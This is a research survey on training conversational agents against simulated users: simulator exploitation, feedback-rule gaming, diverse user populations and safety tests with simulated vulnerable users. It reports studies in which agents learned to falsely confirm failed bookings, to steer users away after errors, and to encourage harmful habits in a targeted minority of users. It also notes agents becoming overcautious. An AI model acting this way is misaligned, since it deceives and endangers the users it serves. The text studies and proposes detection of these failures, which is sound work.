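In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents exploit a predictable simulator more than a varied one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer. They then repeated the training with the customer at a different *temperature*, a setting that controls how much a model's choice of words varies. At 0.1 the customer nearly always gave its most probable reply, and at 1.0 its replies varied more.

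The agent trained with a predictable, low-temperature customer earned higher rewards, and reached them sooner, than the agent trained with a high-temperature customer. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, with two different models as the customer. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the first agent's scores stayed high throughout. With GPT-4.1, its scores rose at first and then fell, and on the retail tasks they dropped sharply after peaking at about 600 to 700 training steps. The second agent's scores with GPT-4.1 stayed stable or kept improving, and eventually overtook the first agent's.

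The higher reward alone would not prove exploitation, because a predictable customer is also easier to serve. The fall with GPT-4.1 is better evidence, because the same agent was still doing well with the model it had trained on. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn phrases that draw extra hints from the simulator, but the score curves don't show what this agent learned. They also don't show which agent would do better with people, since both test customers were language models. The researchers recommend training with more varied simulated users.

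LOGIGEN's main result needs the same caution because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The best agent completed 79.5% of the τ²-bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from. Many of the competing agents were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The final agent trained at the higher temperature, which may have limited exploitation, but a test with the training simulator can't confirm this.

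### Drifting into a private language

A simulated user that learns along with the agent can develop a language with it that no person would understand, because a reward for completing a task depends little on the wording of their messages.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, encountered this problem when they trained agents to negotiate. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls, which they valued differently, and neither knew the other's values. A player could earn up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate people in 5,808 negotiations, then improved it with reinforcement learning against a copy of itself. When they updated both copies, the agents' language diverged from human language. They therefore kept the partner fixed, and after every four reinforcement-learning updates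 they gave the agent one update on human conversations.

Today's developers can add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, which serves a similar purpose. LOGIGEN's training formula includes such a penalty, but Zeng and colleagues set its weight to zero.

Keeping the partner fixed prevented the two copies from changing their language together, but the agent could still exploit the partner's habits. The table gives the agent's average scores with the simulated partner and with people. "Planning" means the agent drafted ten possible messages before each turn, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message with the best expected score.

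| Agent | Score with simulated partner | Score with people | Deals agreed with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Compared with imitation alone, reinforcement learning raised the agent's negotiation score by 1.7 points with the simulated partner but lowered it by 0.4 with people. An agent that combined reinforcement learning with planning scored 2.9 points more than the imitation agent in simulation but no more with people. Lewis and colleagues write that the trained agents also outperformed imitation with people. This is true of planning without reinforcement learning, but it is true of the combined agent only if negotiations that ended without a deal are excluded.

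They attribute the difference to the agents' habit of rephrasing the same demand every turn. The simulated partner tended to give in, whereas people often chose to end without a deal, even though that earned them nothing. The agent with both methods also often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. In the human conversations, such words usually came at the end of a negotiation, so the simulated partner had rarely learned to object to what followed them.

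### Exploiting the feedback rule

People sometimes reward replies that are bad for them. An agent that learns to produce such replies may be exploiting a human tendency that the simulator reproduces accurately.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in four simulated settings. In the therapy setting, users wanted approval for harmful habits such as gambling or drug use. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their opinions. In the booking setting, the agent tried to make a booking for the user, such as a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see.

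The researchers had found that language models were bad at giving an occasional thumbs up or down the way people do, so they had a second model rate each of the agent's replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignored the rest. Training then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

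The original model had already had safety training and behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of the new training, it was encouraging users' harmful habits and agreeing with extreme political views. In the booking setting, users disliked hearing about errors, so the agent learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. Harmful behaviour also increased greatly in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

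Not all real users of a therapy app would reward encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of simulated users who did. Notes in the agent's prompt described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the agent learned to give those users such replies while treating the rest appropriately.

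The notes made these users easy to recognize, so the researchers tried other cues. When the only difference was that one group liked red and the other blue, the agent learned to target the group that liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. In another version, the two groups started with identical messages and the agent could tell them apart only by talking to them. When half the users rewarded harm, the agent behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of conversations with the others.

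### Mitigations and later results

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the agent's scores on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but those tests had hardly detected the problem before. An agent trained with users of whom 2% rewarded harm scored the same as the original model.

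They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. None of the four versions of this filter worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the agent could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the agent from claiming false successes, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter often missed this, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

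An obvious objection is that the researchers built the result into the reward. For a simulated user with a spending problem, they wrote in the rating model's prompt that the user would like the chatbot to approve of overspending, and that users hated replies that refused to engage with them. An agent that maximizes such ratings will learn to approve of overspending. In the advice setting, users who did the harmful thing always had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.

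Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including the booking tool that always fails. They reply that their aim was to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does, and that the 2% result requires only a few users to give feedback like this. Real people may give such feedback because they want validation, because the harm comes later, or because they can't see what the agent did. It was also unclear beforehand whether a safety-trained model would produce the harmful replies, since training could only reinforce what the model wrote.

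This reply is convincing for the booking setting, where users don't need to be unusually vulnerable. Anyone who can't see the error will be happier with a false confirmation until they discover it. The reply is weaker for the therapy setting, because nobody knows how many real users would reward encouragement to take drugs, or how consistently. The experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn to target a small group and that common safeguards can miss it, but they don't show how likely this is in a particular product.

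In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) examined how much the outcome depends on the model and the setting. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in the therapy, advice and political settings. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The rating model predicted how satisfied a user would be, so an agent could also get a higher reward by being warmer or more personal.

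The agents did find safe ways to get high rewards. In the therapy setting, the larger models' highest-rated replies tended to be much less harmful than the smaller models'. This partly answers the objection, because the reward encouraged harmful replies without requiring them. The researchers also measured how much more harmfully each agent treated the users who rewarded harm than it treated other users. This difference shrank with model size in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84) but grew with model size in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). In further experiments, they traced this reversal to features such as whether the prompt described the agent as a therapist and whether the agent had to infer the user's type from the message.

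A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model is safer to train on user feedback. Most existing safety tests didn't predict which models would become harmful. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted this well in the advice setting.

Eshuijs and colleagues also point out that the training method matters. Their own method compared five replies to the same message, so an agent could learn only from replies it was already fairly likely to write. Williams and colleagues selected the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations with different users, which gave rare replies more influence. If 2% of the users in such a batch reward harm, their roughly three conversations could make up nearly a third of the positive examples.

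### A detection procedure

Developers can look for exploitation during training by saving copies of the agent at regular intervals and testing each one with a simulator it hasn't trained on. This *cross-simulator test* should include the agent as it was before training. If the airline's agent improves by 20 points with its training simulator but only 2 with another, most of the improvement probably depends on the first simulator. Comparing only the final scores would be misleading, because the second simulated customer may just be more demanding.

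This test misses any flaw that the simulators share, such as the simulated users' tolerance of too many questions in the 2005 flight-booking experiment. Language models from different companies can also be too cooperative in similar ways, so it is better to test with at least one model trained on real users' messages. Changing the simulator won't reveal that a policy exploits a feedback rule if both simulators rate replies by the same instructions.

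The developer should plot the training reward and the held-out success rate on the same graph. If the reward keeps rising while success falls, as in the LOGIGEN experiment, the developer should stop training and go back to an earlier copy of the agent. Choosing the copy with the best held-out score makes that score a slight overestimate, so the final test needs another simulator or real users. An agent can also exploit its simulator without getting worse elsewhere, so the graph may not reveal the problem. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, training against a role-playing simulator raised the reward but barely changed people's preference for the assistant.

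Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose an agent starts at 80% success with all users, then improves to 82% with 98% of them but fails completely with the other 2%. Its average rises to 80.4%. Developers should therefore plot results separately for each kind of simulated user, though they may not know which groups to separate. Few would think to group users by favorite color, for example.

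Someone should also read the conversations with the highest rewards, because these show what the training is encouraging. Ranking them separately for each kind of user prevents a large group from crowding out a small one. Whoever reads them needs to see the tool calls and results as well as the messages, because a false booking confirmation looks like good service if the tool results are missing. It also helps to give the agent the same message twice and change only the notes about the user, as Williams and colleagues did. In one pair, the agent encouraged a man to take methamphetamine when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, and discouraged him when they described him as open to other ways of coping.

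Reading transcripts works best for behaviour that is obviously wrong. Advice to reconsider a trip because of the weather might be sensible, so a reader can recognize it as a trick only by noticing that it keeps appearing after booking errors. The agent's written reasoning may not reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues asked their trained therapy agent to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

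A program can check some claims automatically. Each time the agent says it has booked a flight, the program can look for the booking in the database. This would catch the false confirmations but miss an agent that talks the customer out of flying, because that agent never claims to have made a booking. The program should also flag every conversation in which a tool returned an error that the agent never mentioned. Advice about gambling or politics can't be checked against a database.

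None of these checks shows how people respond, so the developer should also run small human trials at several points during training. Trials with 100 people each are enough to detect a large change, such as the fall in agreed deals from 76.5% to 57.2% in the negotiation study, but not the fall in average score from 4.7 to 4.3. Each trial should record what happened as well as what people thought, because a customer who receives a false confirmation may give the agent the highest rating. Asking customers again after the travel date would reveal some of these cases.

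Small trials are least useful for finding harm to rare types of user. If 2% of users would reward a harmful reply, a random sample of 100 people has a 13% chance of including none of them, and on average it includes two. Even if the agent harmed both, the developer might dismiss the two conversations as unrelated mistakes. Recruiting more of these vulnerable users would make the pattern easier to find, but would also expose them to the behaviour the developer is worried about.

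## Training and testing with a varied population of simulated users

Suppose an airline tests two booking agents on three types of simulated customer. Decisive customers say clearly which flight they want, undecided ones compare several before choosing, and scattered ones give details a few at a time and later change them. All the figures are invented.

| Customer type | Share of real customers | Success with agent A | Success with agent B |
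| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive | 45% | 90% | 80% |
| Undecided | 45% | 88% | 78% |
| Scattered | 10% | 40% | 70% |

When results are weighted by the customers' shares, A succeeds 84.1% of the time and B 78.1%. Out of 1,000 customers, A completes 60 more bookings than B. But A fails 60 of the 100 scattered customers, while B fails 30.

### Average, weighted and worst-case objectives

For *K* types of user, with weights *w<sub>k</sub>* that add up to 1, a developer can score a policy in two basic ways:

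$$J_{w}(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J(\pi, U_k), \qquad J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{k}\, J(\pi, U_k)$$

The first is the *weighted objective*. If the weights are equal, it becomes the *average objective*, which is 72.7% for A and 76% for B. B has the higher average because scattered customers count for a third of the total. If the other two types stay equally common, B has the higher weighted score whenever scattered customers make up more than 25% of the total.

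The *worst-case objective* scores an agent only by its success rate with the worst-served type, so B ranks first, with 70% to 40%. But an agent that succeeded 71% of the time with every type would rank above B, even though B does much better with most customers. The lowest measured rate is also sensitive to chance. If an agent's true success rate were 80% with each of 20 types, and the developer ran 50 conversations per type, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 69%. As a compromise, the developer can maximize the weighted score among agents that reach some minimum success rate with every type. With a minimum of 65%, the airline would choose B.

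### What should differ between users

These objectives are only useful if the simulated types behave differently. Their goals should vary and include some the agent can't fulfil. Some users should know their booking number and others should have to look for it. Users should also differ in how long they will wait, how they write, whether they answer the question asked, and what they do after a mistake. One customer might correct a wrong date, another might miss it, and a third might leave.

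Giving a language model a new name and occupation often changes little about how it plays a customer. "Maria, a 34-year-old nurse" doesn't specify whether the customer gives her booking number before the agent asks, so the model probably does what an assistant would do. Raising the temperature varies the replies, but doesn't give the customer a different goal or less patience.

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), Chopra and colleagues had a language model write ten personas for each task. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the personas raised the simulated customers' behavioural similarity to people only from 35 to 37 on a 100-point scale. Groups of people scored 88. On the airline and retail tasks together, the personas lowered it from 57 to 49.

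### Groups of real users

One way to simulate types of user that really exist is to group recorded users by their behaviour and simulate each group separately. Rieser and Lemon (2006), in *Cluster-based user simulations for learning dialogue strategies*, used clusters to build simulators for training dialogue systems to ask for clarification. Their simulators' average error was 53% lower than that of a simulator that always chose the most likely action and 34% lower than that of a random baseline, which implies that always choosing the most likely action produced about 40% more error than the random baseline.

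Different groups of users may need separate models. *Multi-trait User Simulation with Adaptive Decoding for Conversational Task Assistants* (2024) reports that a single model trained on all user traits smoothed out their differences, while specialized simulators preserved them. *CUEing User Simulators* avoids fixed groups by learning a numerical representation of the behaviour in each real session. Developers can sample new representations to simulate users who aren't copies of recorded ones.

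### Training with several simulators

A developer who has several simulators can train one agent on all of them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) did this for restaurant search in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, with a framework called MUST. They used a new simulator based on the language model GPT and three of the six simulators that Shi and colleagues had built in 2019.

The adaptive version of MUST first picks simulators with equal probability, for 40,000 of its 100,000 training steps. It then regularly measures the agent's success rate *x<sub>j</sub>* with each simulator and picks the difficult ones more often. Leaving out one small term, the probability of picking simulator *j* is

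$$p_j = \frac{z_j}{\sum_i z_i}, \qquad z_j = \frac{1}{x_j - \tau \min_i x_i}$$

where *τ* determines how strongly training concentrates on the hardest simulator. With agent A's success rates and a *τ* of 0.5, the scattered customer would appear in 63% of training conversations and the other two in about 18% each.

The omitted term is meant to keep the agent from forgetting rarely used simulators. But the formula as printed adds this term to the success rate before taking the reciprocal, which makes these simulators less likely to be picked. The effect is small after the long first phase.

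The table compares the best agent trained on a single simulator with three agents trained on several. For the merged version, Liu and colleagues trained one new simulator on a combination of human conversations and conversations from several simulators.

| Training | Success with three held-out simulators | Success with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single simulator | 92.3% | 84% |
| Merged simulator | 91.3% | 90% |
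| Four simulators, equal shares | 93.4% | 92% |
| Four simulators, adaptive shares | 94.7% | 92% |

Each human result comes from only 50 conversations with five people, so the difference between 84% and 92% could be due to chance. In the 2019 experiment, a policy trained on the same single simulator scored 91% with people, under a slightly different scoring rule. The better argument for using several simulators is that the other three agents, each trained on a single simulator, succeeded with people only 34%, 58% and 76% of the time. A developer who doesn't know which simulator is best can avoid a very bad choice by using them all.

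Adaptive sampling made training faster than using all the simulators equally, but the resulting system did no better with real people. It chose the hardest simulator 45% of the time, which helps if that simulator is hard for the same reasons as some real users, but wastes training if the simulator is hard because it is faulty.

### Difficult customers who can still be served

A simulated customer who never gives the travel date makes a booking task impossible, so the agent's failure doesn't measure its skill. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim and colleagues (2025) scripted four kinds of difficult behaviour but made sure the customer still provides everything the task requires. The customer asks for services the agent can't provide, chats about unrelated topics, gets angry about failures and delays, or sends very short or unfinished messages.

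The simulator divides the customer's goal into pieces and tracks which ones the customer has mentioned. If a message breaks off before giving the number of passengers, the tracker records that detail as unsent, so the customer provides it later. Another language model stops the customer from leaving while the agent still needs to act or get a confirmation. The researchers reran any conversation in which the customer had left something out.

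Unrelated chat was the most damaging behaviour. It reduced success rates by an average of 29% across five agents and two benchmarks, relative to those with cooperative customers. The simulated customers complained when an agent ignored their chat, and weaker agents often reached the limit of 30 steps before finishing the task. With angry customers, all the agents apologized far more often, which also used up steps.

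GPT-4.1-mini did well with single behaviours but worse with combinations. Its success rate on travel and restaurant tasks fell from 92.7% with cooperative customers to 76.1% with customers who both chatted and sent incomplete messages. The rate was 87.6% when the researchers only described these two behaviours in the simulator's prompt.

Shim and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on different mixes of customers. The table gives its success rates.

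| Training conversations | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Unrelated chat | Impatient | Incomplete messages | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative only | 91.6% | 61.2% | 83.1% | 85.1% | 73.0% | 78.8% |
| Difficult types in equal shares | 93.5% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 78.4% | 86.9% |
| More incomplete messages | 91.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 82.3% | 86.6% |

The second mix scores slightly better on the average objective and the third scores better on the worst-case objective, but these differences are small enough to be chance. Adding difficult customers produces a much larger gain, although the same simulator generated both the training and test customers.

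Guaranteeing that tasks are solvable also excludes real customers who leave without giving a necessary detail. An agent that asks for the detail early might keep them from leaving, so a developer can test separately whether the agent asks in time.

### Searching for realistic behaviour

Shim and colleagues chose their four behaviours from marketing research and recorded conversations. Chopra and colleagues' method, *Persona Policies*, searches for behaviours automatically. The search starts with a short program that writes persona instructions for any task. A language model first plans a group of personas together, deciding which behaviours each one has, and then writes detailed instructions for each. The developer adds these instructions to the simulator's usual prompt, leaving the goal and the scoring rule unchanged.

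Another model repeatedly edits the program, and the search keeps versions whose personas score well in test conversations. The score combines two measures based on 19 features, such as words per message and how often the user pushes back. One is the probability, according to a classifier, that a conversation came from a person. The other is *coverage*, which is based on distances between sets of features. For a group of personas *F* and a group of people *H*, the error is

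$$\text{err} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \min_{f \in F} \lVert h - f \rVert + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \min_{h \in H} \lVert f - h \rVert$$

The first part is large if some people have no similar persona, and the second is large if some personas resemble nobody. Coverage is 1 − err/(2*d*), with a minimum of 0, where *d* is the average distance between two people.

In the earlier invented example, one customer writes 2 words per message and another writes 18. Two personas that both write 10 words have an error of 8 + 8 = 16 and a coverage of 1 − 16/32 = 0.5, while two that write 3 and 16 words have a coverage of 0.91. A group of personas gets a higher coverage score for including every kind of person, but how common each kind is has little effect on the score, so the developer still has to set the weights.

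On the retail tasks, the search raised coverage from 0.05 for the ordinary simulator to 0.60, close to the 0.61 for small groups of real people. The program started with general labels such as "terse" and ended with specific instructions, such as to answer only one of the agent's questions at a time. In a blind test, annotators judged 80% of the new simulated customers to be human, the same share as for real customers. The share for the ordinary simulator was 47%.

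Chopra and colleagues then trained one agent on conversations with the ordinary simulator and another on a mix that included the new personas. Thirty-six people had 239 conversations with the two agents. The success rate was 29.5% for the first agent and 36.4% for the second. The researchers report this as a 23% relative improvement. The absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a simple comparison of this size. They also report that, after adjusting for which tasks each agent received, the second agent's odds of success were double the first's.

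### Real profiles and exaggerated instructions

A third source of behaviour is the writing of individual people. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) made 7,275 profiles of users from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Each profile has up to 15 instructions, with examples from that user's messages. One instruction is to use "hmm" when hesitating, and its example is a message where the user does so. The examples show the simulator how strong each habit should be.

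The researchers tested the profiles on 600 conversations, after removing any examples taken from the conversation being tested. A judge model compared each simulated user with the real one on five aspects, such as writing style and pacing. The two matched 24% of the time without a profile and 45% with one. Writing style remained the hardest to imitate, matching 26% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also compared profiles from different demographic groups on retail tasks. With four of six models as the simulator, the agent succeeded more often when the profiles came from highly educated users. They suspect the cause is more formal writing, which would explain why adding only an age or a degree to a prompt may do little. However, randomly reassigning profiles to tasks changed each model's retail results by an average of 5.9 points, so the evidence for a demographic effect is weak.

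Written instructions without examples can have exaggerated effects, which Zhu and colleagues call *Directive Amplification*. Some τ-bench tasks tell the simulated customer to be extremely distraught. Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. Adding the benchmark's behavioural instructions increased GPT-5-mini's average message length from 514 to 1,218 characters and its rate of words expressing frustration from 2.1% to 16.7%, while GPT-4o's rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. The same prompt therefore produces different customers depending on the model, so scores from different simulators aren't comparable.

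Removing these instructions raised the agent's retail success rate with all six simulators, from 61.4% to 68.4% on average. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the instructions had made the tasks artificially difficult. But the largest gain was 16.7 points with GPT-4o, whose tone had hardly changed, while the gain with GPT-5-mini was only 1.8 points, so exaggerated emotion can't explain most of the difference. Some of the instructions may have made the tasks harder in legitimate ways, for example by telling the customer to insist on a refund.

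Adding the real profiles to the stripped tasks lowered success by just over three points on average in each domain. Simulator failures caused some of this drop. In one task, the simulated customer was supposed to cancel two named reservations, but a terse profile led it to ask the agent only to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. The agent should have checked, but the customer had also left out essential information. A tracker like the one Shim and colleagues used could prevent such omissions.

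### When variety costs more than it gains

A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated population is more realistic. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real users. Its success rate was 82 to 84% when three leading commercial models played the user, but about 15 points lower than with real users when two small Qwen models with no special training did.

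Training on too many difficult users can make an agent overcautious. Suppose an extra confirmation question raises success by 30 points with customers who change their minds, but lowers it by 2 points with everyone else because some lose patience. Asking the question raises the overall success rate only if more than 6.25% of customers change their minds. If they make up 25% of the training population but only 2% of real customers, the agent will learn to ask it, lowering its success rate with real customers by about 1.4 points.

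The agent that Chopra and colleagues trained on varied customers may have become more careful. People reported unwanted actions in 10% of its conversations, compared with 19% for the other agent, but its conversations were longer (15.2 turns compared with 13.5). The caution seems to have been worthwhile, since slightly more people rated this agent easy to use.

Variety also takes computing time. Six traits with three levels each give 729 combinations, and testing each one 100 times would take 72,900 conversations. Many of these combinations would describe almost nobody. Using whole profiles of real people avoids such unrealistic combinations, because their traits already occur together. Simulators built to add variety can also make mistakes, which can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021), in *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*,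 therefore limit how much the agent practises with them.

### Setting the weights and holding types out

The airline can estimate its weights by taking a random sample of recent customers and assigning each to a type. It should count customers rather than conversations, because a customer whose problem the current agent keeps failing to solve may write five times. Logs from elsewhere are a poor substitute. For example, WildChat's users are mostly young, and few were trying to change a flight.

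If a program assigns the types, someone should check its labels by hand, especially for rare types. Suppose 2% of customers change their minds, and the program identifies all of them but also wrongly labels 5% of the other customers as changing their minds. The estimated share will be 6.9%, which is high enough to make the extra confirmation question look worthwhile.

A test can use a different mix of customers from real traffic. If 300 conversations were divided in proportion to the airline's shares, only 30 would be with scattered customers, and agent A's 40% success rate with them would have a margin of error of about 18 points. With 100 conversations per type, the margin would be about 10 points. The developer can still weight each type's result by its real share when calculating the overall score, and the margin of error for that score would hardly change.

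Shim and colleagues suggest giving each user type an equal share of training conversations as a reasonable default, with more for types that need special attention or fall below a required minimum. A type may deserve extra weight, even if it is rare, because failure would harm its members more.

Finally, the developer should reserve some types of simulated user for testing. These types should behave differently from those used in training, because the agent may recognize the same underlying behaviour despite new names or wording. Two of MUST's three held-out simulators chose their dialogue acts in the same way as simulators used in training, so the held-out set was only partly new. Chopra and colleagues used a stronger test, with four difficult types of customer designed by other researchers. They found that adding their own personas to the training data improved success with these customers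 by 17% in relative terms on the retail tasks, but by only 8% on the airline and retail tasks combined.

If there are only a few types of simulated user, the developer can leave out each one in turn, train the agent on the rest, and test it on the omitted type. If an agent succeeds with 70% of scattered customers after training with them but only 45% when they are left out, its skill with them depends on having trained on that type. Real customers of a type the developer didn't simulate may then get worse service.

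## Simulating vulnerable users for safety tests and safety training

*Vulnerable users* are people whose age, state of mind or dependence on a system makes a harmful reply more likely or more damaging. A bad reply to someone who can no longer cope may put them in danger, which is more serious than the missed flight that may result from serving an airline customer badly.

Testing a chatbot with a single message about self-harm misses harms that build up over many acceptable-looking replies. For example, reassuring an anxious person every few minutes can keep the anxiety going, even though doing it once may be kind. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. In the paper's simulated conversations, chatbots' behaviour became more concerning from turn to turn, most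 steeply with users who had signs of mania or psychosis.

Testing an unproven chatbot on people at risk is hard to justify. After a harmful reply, the tester would have to either let the conversation continue, exposing the person to more harm, or step in and never learn how it would have continued. Healthy volunteers could pretend to be at risk, but in *VERA-MH*, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) rejected this option as ethically questionable, expensive and hard to scale.

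### Designing a case

In an invented case, Nora is 16 and has slept badly since her best friend moved away. She has begun giving away things she cares about, which can be a warning sign of suicide. She trusts an aunt who lives nearby, but her father dismisses her worries. Her first message asks only for help writing a note to go with the guitar she is giving her cousin.

Such details need a clinical source. For *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test with simulated 13- to 17-year-olds, clinicians based cases on their practice or invented plausible ones, and a second clinician checked each case. Weilnhammer and colleagues' SIM-VAIL test combines five vulnerabilities, such as depression, with six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. Belli and colleagues assigned most characteristics of their 100 personas at random, then had clinicians check the list.

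The designer also has to decide what Nora reveals and when. If the chatbot asks how she is, she might say plainly that she has been thinking about suicide, hint at it, deny it or admit only to being tired. Mock and colleagues compare such answers by copying the conversation up to the chatbot's question and continuing each copy with a different answer. They do the same after the chatbot suggests outside help, which the teenager either accepts or declines, and after it sets a limit, which the teenager accepts, tries to get around or challenges with emotional pressure.

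Nora should respond to good replies as well as bad ones. Early simulated users in VERA-MH thanked the chatbot profusely whatever it wrote, so Belli and colleagues told the simulated users to end the conversation once they no longer expected useful answers. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) uses a more persistent user, who keeps asking for the same reassurance in different words.

SAFE-Teen conversations last up to 20 exchanges. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a limit of 20 turns sometimes left no time for safety planning when the user revealed several risks. Some tests stop as soon as the chatbot fails, which saves money but could hide a later recovery. Weilnhammer and colleagues used this rule, but continuing the stopped conversations hardly changed their results. VERA-MH's clinical validation required every conversation to end with the chatbot's reply, so that the chatbot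 could respond to a late disclosure.

The scoring rubric should count failures to help as well as harmful responses. A good chatbot would notice that Nora is giving things away, ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and suggest that she talk to her aunt rather than her father. It would also provide crisis contacts if she were in danger, and wouldn't present itself as a substitute for people. VERA-MH's judge model answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions. In each category, the most serious questions come first, and the first "yes" sets the rating and identifies the fault.

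The test also needs a harmless version of Nora, a user who sends the same first message but is giving away the guitar because she has bought a better one. The chatbot should help her with the note without treating her request as an emergency. One in ten VERA-MH personas and one in five K-Bench cases involve no risk.

### Simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots

Mock and colleagues expanded 106 cases into 983 variants and ran them with 18 chatbots, producing 32,555 conversations. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenagers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the replies against 22 criteria. Half of the conversations included a prompt that identified the user as a teenager and instructed the chatbot to put safety first and discourage emotional dependence.

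The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it. A chatbot failed a criterion for a whole case if it failed in any of that case's variants, so these rates are not shares of conversations. When Mock and colleagues compared teenagers by whether they accepted help, the failure rates without the prompt were only 19.9% for those who accepted and 23.7% for those who declined.

The prompt helped much more with some problems than with others:

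| Failure | Without prompt | With prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraging or not addressing emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding inadequately to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

Even the large improvement on emotional dependence came mostly from replies going from failing to partly adequate. With the prompt, 67% of results were partly adequate and only about 18% fully met the criterion.

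In the copied conversations without the prompt, teenagers' pushing back on a limit raised failures by 11.8 percentage points for mental-health diagnosis and 9.7 for medication advice. With the prompt, the increases were 9.9 and 7.7 points. These figures cover only conversations in which the chatbot had first set a limit. Declining outside help raised emotional-dependence failures by 17.6 points without the prompt and 1.6 with it.

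Younger children are harder to imitate. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a language model played children aged 7 to 11 in five-turn conversations. Human annotators considered 70% of its questions clearly child-like and found minor problems in another 26%.

### A deliberately difficult user

SIM-VAIL looks for weaknesses more aggressively. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 types of user, and each type talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude was told to stay in character and choose messages likely to cause a safety failure, but not to ask for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. The results therefore show how chatbots respond to deliberate pressure, but they can't be used to estimate how often a depressed person would receive a harmful reply.

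Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Simulated users without a mental-health problem pursued the same six aims and got less concerning replies, so the chatbots' behaviour depended on more than the user's aim.

The best chatbot, Sonnet 4.5, was also the model playing the users. When GPT-5 served as both user and judge instead, Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that this rules out an advantage from using models of the same family, but they repeated the test only for Sonnet 4.5, and the other eight chatbots might also have scored differently with GPT-5. In a separate check, four judge models tended to rate their own replies as less concerning than other judges did.

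### Comparing judge models with clinicians

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a check by clinicians of VERA-MH's scoring on 90 conversations, in which three models each played ten users with each of three chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation, from a group of six employed by Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier trial with 15 clinicians, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), had found relatively low agreement, and the later group received more training and clearer definitions.

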